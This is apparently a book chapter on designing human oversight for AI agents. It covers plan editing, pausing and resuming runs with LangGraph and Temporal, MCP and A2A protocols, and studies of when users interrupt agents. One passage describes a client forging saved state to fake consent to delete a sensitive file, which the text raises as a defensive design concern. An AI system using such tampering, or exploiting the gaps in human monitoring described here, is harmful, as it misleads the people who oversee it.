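The right form of input also depends on whether the step has a correct answer. To check an order number, the clerk needs the order record on the same screen. The tone of an email is a matter of taste, so a choice between versions is more useful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues turned Soylent, the crowd-powered text editor, into a model chain that finds wordy sentences, writes shorter versions and combines them into texts of different lengths. Choosing one with a slider takes the user much less effort than correcting each sentence, but it limits them to the versions the model has written.

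### Guiding a run through its plan

A designer can't decide in advance which of an agent's outputs to show the person. A written plan gives the person something to correct before the agent produces those outputs.

When a user types a request into Magentic-UI, a lead agent called the Orchestrator decides whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't. It then writes a plan that gives each step a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. Before accepting the plan, the user can edit it, describe a change in a message or ask for a new one. During the run, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

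Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as small computer programs instead of lists of sentences. Programs can express more complicated plans, but most users would find them harder to read. Their plans were short, with a median of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. A user can read two steps in seconds, but such a plan leaves most of the decisions to the agent.

The software treats the user as another agent on the team, alongside those that browse the web, write code and handle files. The Orchestrator assigns steps by reading a short description of each team member. The user is described as someone who can't write code but can operate the same web browser as the browsing agent and help with tasks such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. Developers can make the system ask for help more or less often by rewriting this description.

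To measure the value of this help, the researchers used a language model to simulate the user. They gave the system 162 questions from GAIA, a test that can require web searches, reading files and running code. The agents always ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one version, a stronger model, o4-mini, simulated the user. In another, GPT-4o simulated the user, with a human-written plan for solving each question and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

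| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model, with a human-written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The last column understates how much help the system received. Mozannar and colleagues present the result as a large gain from very little help, but the simulated user also gave feedback on plans and supplied an answer whenever the agents failed to produce one. With the stronger model, correct answers rose by about 20, while the agents asked for help on only about seven questions. At least 13 of the extra correct answers must therefore have come from plan feedback, answers supplied by the simulated user, or chance differences between runs. In the version with the human-written plans, the simulated user gave the final answer to 18% of the questions, or about 29. The experiment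 doesn't isolate the effect of the plan feedback.

A simulated user also reads every plan and never gets bored. But it waits for the system to ask, whereas a real person can step in at any time, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback. Whether that holds for real users depends on how carefully they read the plans. Better agents also need less help. By July 2025, the best system on the GAIA leaderboard answered 80% of the benchmark's separate test questions without a user.

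The simulated user with the weaker model and inside information helped more than the one with the stronger model and no inside information, and this difference is probably more informative than either score. A person doesn't need to be more capable than the agent to improve a plan, as long as they have information the agent lacks. In a separate study with 12 real users, seven often edited the plan before the run, usually to add personal preferences that the agent couldn't have inferred, however capable it was.

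### Dividing the plan between a person and an agent

Magentic-UI's Orchestrator decides which steps to hand to the user, whereas *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists that leaves this choice to the researcher. An agent proposes a plan for a research question, such as how to collect feedback from users, and the researcher uses a switch beside each step to assign it to the agent or to themselves. The agent works through its own steps and stops when it reaches one of the researcher's. For example, a scientist might let the agent list topics, choose a few important papers personally, and then have the agent search for work related to those papers.

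Cocoa also combines both kinds of feedback. The researcher can open a completed step and correct its output, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers or adding ones that the agent missed. The researcher can also rewrite a step in the plan, and the software then detects and replaces later steps that no longer make sense. For example, if a search for papers becomes a search for authors, it replaces a later step that summarises the papers.

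Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, to work on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower. They spent 34% of the session passively reading output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat. Ratings for ease of use and overall usefulness didn't differ significantly, though with so few people the study could have missed a modest difference. Nobody scored the accuracy of the results, so the study is good evidence that Cocoa gave people more control, but not that it improved their work.

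The participants accepted most of what the agent proposed. Of 86 completed steps, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. In the lab, most of them gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially reading papers closely, making strategic decisions and working out the central idea. A short trial may therefore underestimate how much people want to do themselves.

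### When editing the plan does harm

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether involving people in planning improves the result. They analysed data from 248 people who worked online with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Three of its plans were good and three had flaws. One group of participants could edit the plan before the run, a second could correct or replace each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

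Averaged over all six tasks, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, but individual tasks gave very different results. These are the shares of runs that ended correctly:

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
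| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. A tutorial had explained this limit, and participants who could edit the plan had a button to split the step in two, but only about one in nine of them got a correct result.

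The alarm plan needed no changes, and editing it made the results worse. Participants also lowered the average quality of the other two good plans. One possible reason is that people with an editing tool feel they ought to use it, much as some of Soylent's paid workers did more than the job required. Deleting a step was the most common button edit, with 394 uses, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one. It's easy to delete a detail that the agent needs.

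Editing didn't help people judge which plans to trust either. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, and counted trusting a good plan or distrusting a flawed one as right. All four groups were right about half the time. Somebody who trusted every plan would get the same score, since half the plans were good. For the three flawed plans, no group was right more than 27% of the time. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

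These results look worse for plan editing than those from Magentic-UI and Cocoa, but the participants knew less about their tasks. They were carrying out a stranger's request and knew little beyond what the agent had already read. They had no preferences about the trip to Japan and no experience with the bank. Cocoa's users were experts working on their own projects, and the more helpful of Magentic-UI's simulated users had a human-written solution. The agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* was also weak and its planning format unusually strict, so the exact percentages won't apply to current systems.

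This is a reason for designers to ask people for missing information rather than general approval of a plan. The manager of the kitchen shop, who knows that a supplier has recalled one model of blender, should have an easy way to put that into the plan. A temporary clerk who knows only the written policy has little to add and may help more by checking the finished decision.

### Effort, errors and obstacles

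Correcting outputs takes little thought each time, but the work grows with the number of runs. If a clerk at the shop spends 15 seconds on each summary, 400 requests a day take 100 minutes. A manager might spend an hour improving the plan for refunds, and the shop could then use it for months. In Magentic-UI, after a successful run, the user can ask the system to write a plan based on everything that happened, including the user's own messages, and then edit it, save it and reuse it for similar tasks. However, an error in a saved plan affects every run that uses it. A plan is also useful for a one-time task, because reading it takes seconds and can prevent a long run in the wrong direction.

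The two kinds of input also catch different errors. A reader of the plan can notice that the agent has misunderstood the goal, chosen the wrong website or left out a step. Correcting actions one at a time won't necessarily make up for a missing step. In the currency task, nobody who could correct only actions got it right. But many errors don't exist yet when a person reads the plan. In the trip to Japan, the plan was good but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so only people who could correct its actions did noticeably better. Across the whole experiment, 235 of the 717 attempts with a high-quality plan still failed, nearly all because an action had wrong details or the agent couldn't produce a valid action at all. Current agents would surely make fewer such errors, but reading the plan still wouldn't reveal them.

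Neither correcting steps nor editing the plan works well by itself when something unexpected happens. Suppose the shop's plan is to offer a replacement before a refund, and the blender goes out of stock. A clerk can correct the email to one customer, but the next hundred emails will contain the same offer. Changing the plan fixes them all, if the system allows changes during a run. The system in *Plan-Then-Execute* didn't, so participants who noticed a missing step during the run couldn't add it. Guidance that includes its purpose is more likely to remain useful when circumstances change. If the manager writes that the customer should have a working blender or the money within a week, the agent has some basis for choosing a refund when there are no blenders left.

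Magentic-UI and Cocoa both let users make changes during a run, but users of both ran into problems. Ten of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study tried to change the plan along the way, with mixed success, and some found that the agent ignored the change. Some Cocoa users wanted to keep steps that the software had replaced, because their results were still useful. Three Magentic-UI users found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the plan containing it. The system could reasonably treat the request as approval and ask again only if the new plan differs in some other way.

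## Pausing a run and resuming it later

A person may take days to answer. If the kitchen shop's model proposes a refund late on Friday, the clerk may not see it until Monday. Keeping the program open all weekend would tie up a computer, and a restart would erase its work. Pausing the run avoids both problems because the software saves the run's state as a checkpoint, frees the computer, and continues from the checkpoint once the clerk has answered.

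### From question to answer

For the refund, a pause works like this:

1. The run reaches the pause. The model has read the complaint, looked up the order and drafted an email, and its next tool call would pay $120 to the customer's card.
2. The software saves the state in a database under an identifier, such as refund-4417. The state includes the complaint, the order, the decision, the draft and the exact payment that the model proposed.
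3. The process that was executing the run becomes free for other work.
4. The software sends the clerk the question, with the identifier attached, by email, in a chat message or in a list of pending refunds.
5. On Monday, the clerk answers, and the answer comes back with the same identifier.
6. The software loads the state, adds the answer and continues, possibly on a different computer.

The language model's part of a paused run is easy to save. The model generally keeps nothing between calls, and each call includes the conversation so far as text, so saving that text is enough to resume the conversation. Anything outside the text is harder to save. If an agent logged in to a supplier's website on Friday, the site will probably have logged it out by Monday, so the developer has to plan for the agent to log in again.

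### Two ways to save a run

LangGraph is LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs, in which each node is code that does one step and the edges determine which node runs next. A developer can call the `interrupt` function anywhere inside a node. The function stops the node and passes a question to the program that started the run. LangGraph saves the state under an identifier called the thread ID and waits as long as necessary. To resume, the program starts the graph again with the person's answer and the same thread ID, because a different ID would start a new, empty run.

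The run stops at the exact line of the pause, but when it resumes, the node restarts from its beginning. According to LangChain, any code in the node before the pause runs again. Nodes that had already finished do not run again. When the restarted node reaches `interrupt` again, the function returns the answer instead of stopping, and the node continues.

In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, a team described nodes that did some work and then paused so that a person could check it. The work ran again when the node resumed, but the team wanted it to happen only once. They had found an internal flag that shows when a node is resuming, but it also switches on when the software retries a failed node. The alternative was to split each node in two, which they called "ceremony forced by the runtime".

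Durable execution is a different design, in which the software keeps a log of events and uses it to rebuild the state. Temporal, a durable execution platform, separates a program into main code, which decides what happens next, and "activities", which do anything that touches the outside world, such as calling a model or making a payment. Phillip explains in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* that a run uses no computing power while it waits for a person. When the answer arrives, the software can rebuild the run by executing the main code again from its first line. When the code reaches an activity that has already finished, it takes the result from the log instead of repeating the activity.

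Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* illustrates this with a pizza order. The program measures the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends the bill. If the computer crashes partway through, the program reruns, reads the distance from the log and continues. TurKit did much the same with its workers' answers. Mistral AI, a developer of language models, uses replay in its workflow product.

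Replay works only if the main code takes the same path every time. In another of Temporal's examples, a program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first time, it draws 84 and waits. During replay, it draws 14 and skips the wait, so its next action doesn't match the log. The software then keeps retrying and failing until a developer fixes the cause. A language model can also give a different answer each time, so every model call has to be an activity, with its answer recorded in the log.

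Temporal also ends a run if its log reaches 51,200 events or 50 megabytes. An approval with reminders typically uses 40 to 80 events, so the limit hardly matters for refunds. But each model or tool call adds about eight events, so an agent would reach the limit after roughly 6,400 calls, or sooner if it stores long documents in the log. Before then, the developer can have the run start a fresh log that contains only its current state.

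| | Graph checkpoint (LangGraph) | Event history (Temporal) |
|---|---|---|
| What the software saves | The state after each step | A log of actions and their results |
| Where the code restarts | At the beginning of the paused node | At the beginning of the program |
| What happens to a payment made just before the pause | It repeats if it's in the same node | It doesn't repeat if it's a finished activity |
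| What the developer must ensure | Code before the pause is safe to repeat | The main code takes the same path each time |

### How a refund gets paid twice

Suppose the shop pays small refunds without asking, but wants a clerk to check the email. A developer using LangGraph might put both in one node, shown here in simplified code:

```
node finish_refund:
    pay(card, $120)
    draft = model("Write to the customer about the refund")
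    answer = pause("Send this email?", draft)
    if answer is "approve":
        send(draft)
```

On Friday, the node pays $120, writes a draft and pauses. On Monday, the clerk approves the draft, and the node starts again from the top. It pays another $120 and calls the model again, which may word the email differently. This time `pause` returns the clerk's approval, so the node sends the new email. The customer has now received $240 and an email that the clerk never saw.

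Every further pause in the node adds another payment. If the clerk's first answer is unusable and a loop inside the node prompts the clerk again, the total comes to $360. LangChain warns against such loops because each new answer makes the node replay all the earlier rounds. It recommends asking once, leaving the node, and returning to it if the answer is invalid.

The shop can fix the problem by dividing the work into several nodes:

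```
node write_email:
    draft = model("Write to the customer about the refund")

node check_email:
    answer = pause("Send this email?", draft)

node finish:
    if answer is "approve":
        pay(card, $120, key = run_id + ":refund")
        send(draft, key = run_id + ":email")
```

The software saves the draft before the pause, so the customer gets the text the clerk approved. The node that contains the pause now does nothing else, so repeating it is harmless. In this version the payment also waits for the clerk. If the shop still wants to pay on Friday, it can put the payment in its own node before `write_email`.

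Moving the payment doesn't rule out paying twice. If the payment goes through but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the software can't distinguish this from a payment that never happened, so it may try again. The keys in the last node prevent a second payment. These labels are called idempotency keys because they make the payment idempotent, meaning that requesting it twice has the same effect as requesting it once. The payment system stores the key with the payment. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the original result and moves no money.

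Temporal needs these keys too, because it skips only the activities its log records as finished. If a computer crashes after making a payment but before recording it, Temporal will retry the payment. Phillip recommends building the key from the identifiers of the run and the step, which are the same on every attempt. If the key were a new random number each time, the payment system wouldn't recognize the retry as a duplicate. Using the order number alone would block a legitimate second refund on the same order. The developer should also check how long the payment system keeps keys, since a pause may last longer.

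If the payment system doesn't support keys, the software can check for an existing refund before paying. This check is weaker than a key because two processes could both find no refund and then both pay.

### What the clerk can answer

The clerk can approve the proposal, edit it, reject it or reply in words. If the clerk approves, the software executes the saved tool call unchanged. If the clerk edits the proposal, for example by lowering the amount from $120 to $90 because the customer is keeping part of the blender, the software executes the edited call. A rejection prevents the payment, but the run still needs a next step, and a model that isn't given the reason may propose the same refund again. If the clerk replies with something like "ask her for a photo first", the model chooses the next step, and any new payment it proposes needs its own approval.

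As with any correction, the software then has to redo the later steps that depend on the edit, including the draft email, which still promises $120.

An edit can also be wrong. LangGraph can check that an answer has the right form, for example that the amount is a number, but that check won't catch a clerk typing 1,200 instead of 120. Any limit on the payments the model can propose should therefore apply to the clerk's edits too.

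If another system, such as the finance department's, handles approvals, LangChain recommends treating an edited request as a new one. Otherwise the shop could pay an amount the finance manager never approved.

Temporal's *Approval Pattern* recommends storing each decision along with who made it, when and why. If a refund later turns out to be wrong, the shop can find out who approved it and why.

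### Approvals that are out of date

Between Friday and Monday, the customer might accept a replacement, her bank might reverse the original charge, or another clerk might refund her by hand. The idempotency key won't prevent a second refund after the manual one, because the manual one didn't use that key. LangChain therefore advises developers to look up outside facts again after a long pause, before taking an action that depends on them. The shop can save the facts that the clerk saw and compare them with the current ones:

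```
if order_facts_now differ from order_facts_shown:
    ask again, showing what changed
else:
    pay
```

This check should run immediately before the payment, so that little can change in between. It should cover only the facts that matter to the refund, such as the amount already refunded and whether the shop has sent a replacement. If it compared the whole customer record, the clerk would have to answer the same question again whenever the customer's phone number changed.

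An expiry date protects against changes that the check doesn't cover. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, warns that without one, saved state can still resume an operation long after the data and consent behind it have changed. The shop might let an approval expire after a day and cancel the paused run if the customer withdraws the request.

### When nobody answers

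LangGraph waits indefinitely for a person to respond by default, and Temporal's guide lists not setting a deadline as a common mistake. In one of Temporal's examples, the software waits for the first approver until a deadline, then emails a manager and waits another 24 hours. If the manager doesn't answer either, it rejects the request. The software stores the deadlines with the run, so a restart doesn't reset them.

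Published examples use very different deadlines. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits five minutes by default, while an expense-approval example from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, waits seven days. Five minutes is convenient for a demonstration, but with that deadline the shop's workflow would reject a refund if the clerk were at lunch.

The best default after the deadline depends on which requests are waiting. In the earlier example, paying a refund that isn't due costs $200, and refusing one that is due costs $40. If clerks see every request and 95% of the refunds are due, paying at the deadline costs an average of $10 and refusing costs $38. But if an automatic screen sends clerks only the suspicious requests, as it did in that example, about 70% of those refunds are due. Paying then costs an average of about $59 and refusing about $28, so the shop should refuse.

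Those averages apply only if customers don't know the rule. Someone who discovers that the shop pays unanswered requests on Sunday night can submit a false claim on Friday afternoon. Doing nothing is usually the safer default for an action that nobody can undo.

The clerk may also answer after the deadline, when the manager has already decided. Temporal's sample agent gives each question its own identifier and ignores answers that don't match the pending question. The same check can stop an old answer from approving a newer proposal. The software also has to handle duplicates, because Temporal can occasionally deliver an answer twice.

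Clerks should be able to see whether their answers counted. Temporal's basic way of sending an answer, a "signal", confirms only that the server received it. An "update" returns a result from the run itself, so the screen can show the clerk if the request has already closed.

### Waiting for several people

A $3,000 oven refund might need someone in the warehouse to confirm that the oven has come back and someone in finance to approve the payment. If the workflow handles these steps in separate branches and both pause at the same time, LangGraph gives each pause its own identifier, which the program uses to match each answer to its question.

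Several pauses inside one node are riskier, because LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order. Suppose a node shows a clerk the question "Is the jug cracked in this photo?" only when the model's confidence is low, and then shows "Pay $120?" The clerk answers yes to the photo question, and the node restarts. If the model's confidence is high this time, the node skips the photo question, so "Pay $120?" becomes the first pause and receives the clerk's "yes" about the photo. LangChain tells developers to keep the order the same and never to skip a pause conditionally. Putting each question in its own node avoids the problem.

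People can also answer one after another. Temporal gives an example with three levels of approval, each with its own deadline. A rejection at any level ends the process, which saves the later approvers' time. But if each level can take up to 24 hours, the first approval may be two days old when the third person agrees, which is another reason to check the facts just before paying.

### Updating the software during a pause

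A run that pauses for a week may resume in a newer version of the software. LangGraph uses a node's name to find where to resume. If a developer renames or removes that node, the paused run can't resume, although LangChain says finished runs are unaffected. According to LangChain, renaming a piece of saved data or making an optional field compulsory can also break an old checkpoint. Changing the edges between existing nodes is safe.

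The fix for the double payment is a change of this kind because it removes `finish_refund`, where some of Friday's runs are still waiting. The developer has to keep a node with that name, but without the payment line, until those runs have finished.

In Temporal, a new version of the code can break a run by changing the order of its actions, because replay then no longer matches the log. Temporal demonstrates this with a research agent that stops working after a routine update. Resetting the agent to a point before the change gets it running again but discards the results of model calls the developer has already paid for.

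Temporal's *Worker Versioning* describes two main ways to avoid this. A developer can pin each run to the version it started on and keep that version available until the run finishes. Alternatively, the developer can let runs move to new versions automatically and add branches to the code that keep old runs on their old path. Temporal's *Versioning* calls these branches patches, and developers can remove them once the old runs have ended and their logs are no longer stored. For agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends pinning each run and moving it to the newest version whenever it starts a new log.

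Pinning can preserve old rules along with old code. If the refund policy is part of the program and the manager corrects it on Saturday, a pinned run will still apply Friday's policy on Monday. The shop should keep any rule whose changes must take effect immediately in a database, and have every run read it just before paying. A deadline for answers also helps, because if every question expires after seven days, the developer won't have to keep old versions for much longer than a week.

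### Carrying the question between systems

The program that needs an answer and the screen where the clerk gives it may come from different companies, so they need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application contains a client, which sends requests to a server that provides the tool. When a tool needs something from the user, the server can request it through the client, a process called elicitation.

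Until the revision of 28 July 2026, the server sent its question while the original tool call stayed open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* replaces this with a method closer to a pause:

1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server ends the call with a result marked "input required". This can contain the question and a string that encodes the state of the work.
3. The client gets the answer from the user.
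4. The client sends the original request again, with the answer and the unchanged string.
5. The server finishes the job or asks another question.

The server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls, and a different copy of the server can handle the second. However, the tool's code starts again from the top, as Körbächer points out, so a payment made before the question is asked can happen again here too.

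The client now effectively holds the checkpoint, and a dishonest client could alter it. In Körbächer's example, a server asks for permission to delete three files. The client changes the saved state to show that the user has already agreed, and substitutes a sensitive system file. MCP requires servers to protect state that affects permissions or actions, for example with a cryptographic signature, and to reject it if someone has changed it. It also recommends tying the state to one user and one request, with a short expiry. A client could still submit the same valid state twice before it expires, so a payment tool must keep its own record of completed requests.

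A server can ask its question by sending a form with simple fields, such as text, numbers and choices, or by directing the user to a web page. The Model Context Protocol prohibits forms that request passwords or payment credentials, so the server has to request those through a web page. The user can accept, decline or cancel. Cancelling covers cases such as the user closing the window or a page failing to load, so the server can ask again later instead of treating it as a refusal. Accepting a web page means only that the user agreed to open it, so the server still has to check whether they finished there.

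A short expiry doesn't suit a clerk who is away for the weekend. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer waits. The server creates a task and gives the client an identifier for it. The client checks the task from time to time and sends the answer when the status changes to "input required". If the client has stored the identifier, it can resume after a crash. Both client and server have to support the extension, and not all clients do. A client can also request cancellation, but the protocol doesn't require the server to stop, so a clerk who cancels a refund should check whether the payment went through.

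Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a standard for passing work from one agent to another. The shop's agent might ask a courier company's agent to investigate a damaged parcel. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the nine states a task can be in. Two of them, "input required" and "authentication required", mean the task has stopped until something arrives from outside. If the courier's agent needs a photograph of the box, it sets the task to "input required". The shop then sends the photograph with the task's identifier, and the work continues. *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, explains that a finished or cancelled task can't restart, so clients begin a new one for any follow-up.

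The shop's software can detect that the courier needs something by checking the task periodically, by keeping a connection open, or by registering a web address for notifications. For a wait of several days, periodic checks or notifications work better than an open connection. The same notification may arrive more than once, so the software should avoid sending the clerk the same question twice.

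A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a third standard, would reuse MCP's forms and answers but send the question directly over a connection that stays open. This is simpler while the user is at the screen, but a run that waits several days would need to be saved some other way.

None of these standards guarantees that a person gives the answer. The guide to MCP's task extension lets the client present a question to either the user or a model, and in A2A the other party is often another agent. If the courier asks whether it may charge a $15 inspection fee, the shop's agent could agree without anyone at the shop knowing. If a person must make the decision, the server can send them to a web page where they log in, and it can check that they are the user who started the request.

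## Stepping in while the model is working

A designer decides in advance where a run pauses. People also step in at unplanned moments, such as when the agent has opened the wrong page or is taking too long, or when they've changed their minds. The agent then has to fit the change into half-finished work.

### Adding a message, stopping and taking over

The lightest intervention is to add a message while the run continues. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent is preparing a $120 refund for the cracked blender when the customer writes again to ask for store credit instead. The clerk passes this on without stopping the agent. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant for programmers that adds such a message to the conversation and takes it into account at its next safe decision point. If a payment is already under way, the message will probably arrive too late to prevent it.

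As with any correction, the later steps that depend on the change must be redone, but here the model itself has to work out which ones, including anything it has already typed into the payment form.

Stopping the run prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones, and a payment request sent just before the clerk pressed stop may still go through. The agent therefore has to check what happened before it continues, and it also needs information about what was wrong. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to return to planning as soon as a run goes wrong instead of correcting it along the way. That fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more mistakes when the record already contains some. A new plan may therefore help less if the old mistakes stay in the conversation.

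In a takeover, the person operates the tools directly and then hands the work back. The clerk might pay the customer a partial refund of $90. The agent's record still shows an unpaid refund of $120, so the agent has to look at the order again before doing anything else. The software can help by adding the clerk's actions to the trace. If the clerk's change conflicts with the original instructions, the agent also has to decide which to follow.

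### When and why people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent. Each person did 20 tasks, and the resulting 400 runs form a dataset called CowCorpus. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. The agent used GPT-4o and ran in CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each proposed action so the user can allow it, pause the agent or take over.

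On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 actions and the person 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and pick which attempt to submit, so the worst runs are probably missing.

People gave several reasons for stepping in. Some were correcting an error, such as a filter chosen too early, or breaking a loop in which the agent kept repeating a useless action. Others saw the agent heading for something they didn't want. Sometimes it had ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the user hadn't stated the condition, as when people asked for toothpaste and thought of the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. People also took over when parts of a website, such as drop-down menus or CAPTCHAs, were too awkward for the agent, or to prevent a mistake they couldn't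 reverse.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people step in. Eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three object-handling tasks, and they could take control at any time. A separately trained program estimated how promising the robot's situation was at each moment. People tended to take over after recent progress had stalled or reversed. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not they stepped in. Their corrections were often poor. In the same situations, the fully trained robot preferred different actions with higher estimated value.

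A study of eight people and a simulated robot is weak evidence about office work, but the looping agents in CowCorpus suggest something similar. If people mostly react to stalled progress, they will interrupt an agent that is stuck but miss one that quickly does the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer, because there is no delay to notice.

### Four styles of supervision

Guo and colleagues also grouped participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late in the run they did it, and whether they gave control back.

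| Style | How often the person steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent does most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | The person usually keeps control |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The person consistently hands back |

The researchers told the sorting program to form four groups, so the number four isn't a finding, and 20 people are few to divide among four groups. The measure of handing back is also rough. An intervention counts as a handback only if the agent takes at least one more action afterward, so someone who lets the agent do everything except the final click counts as keeping control. Still, the styles call for different software. A person who always finishes the job needs to see clearly what the agent has already done, while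 a person who makes one correction and leaves needs the agent to detect it.

The researchers then trained models to predict interventions from the history of the run, the current web page and the agent's proposed action. The best one, a version of the open model Gemma, was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps, up from 23.9% before training. But people had stepped in at only 37 of those steps, so a program that never predicted an intervention would have been just as accurate. The trained model flagged 16 steps, 8 of them correctly, and missed the other 29 interventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and time to reason, caught 21 of the 37 but flagged about 95 steps.

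A more accurate predictor would still copy people's habits. If people overlook confident mistakes, a model trained on their interventions will tend to miss them too.

Guo and colleagues built a predictor into a new version of the extension, which prompted users to step in only where it predicted they would intervene. Users rated this version 36.8% higher on average across questions about effort, control, speed and the like. The researchers attribute the gain entirely to the predictions, but their comparison can't establish that. Sixteen people rated the new version, 12 of them newcomers, and their scores were compared with the original participants' scores for the old version. The new version also required less constant attention, which users might have liked even if its timing was no better than chance. A third version that interrupted equally often at random moments would have tested this.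 The ratings also measure satisfaction, not whether people completed more tasks correctly.

### Active monitoring or less review?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people, though all of them were using Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that begins when the agent starts and ends when it finishes, asks something or is stopped.

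Anthropic used a model to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
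| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. In its view, new users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, saw less significance in the difference, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

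The increase from 5% to 9% is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it looks. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving actions. The rate is also per turn, and a longer turn gives a person more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt set off about 12 actions for users who appeared to be experts at the task and about 5 for those who appeared to be novices. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but if turns lengthen with experience by a similar proportion, experienced users don't interrupt more often per action.

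The people with the most sessions were also heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The sample covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

Most importantly, the interruption rate doesn't show what share of mistakes people catch. Interrupting 9% of turns might be excellent supervision if one turn in ten contains a mistake that a watcher could see, but if one in three does, people miss most of the mistakes. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. If the reasons in the table apply equally to experienced users, they stop only about 3% of turns to supply context or corrections.

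*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the eight months of data. Claude stopped to ask a question less often, in about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted. Counting only interruptions misses most of the supervision, because users objected to the result after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so it was often easier to wait for the agent to finish.

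When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, users objected about as often as in other sessions. They were still paying attention, but they missed a good deal. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent had both written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent's larger share of the code isn't necessarily the cause.

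On balance, experienced users seem to keep watching, but these figures don't measure whether they catch as many errors as they would by approving each action.

A person's expertise also affects what their intervention achieves. Anthropic's study of expertise covered about 400,000 sessions, some of which ran into verifiable trouble, such as failed tests. Users rated as experts reached a verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, and novices in 4%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of theirs, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a person who understands the problem can plausibly give a stuck agent more useful directions.

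The February figures also describe an older version of the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most individual and team plans now start in a mode where software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Those interruptions presumably include approval prompts, so the figure doesn't show that users choose to step in less often. But with fewer interruptions, even beginners now have to decide for themselves when to check what Claude is doing.

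### New instructions in the middle of a task

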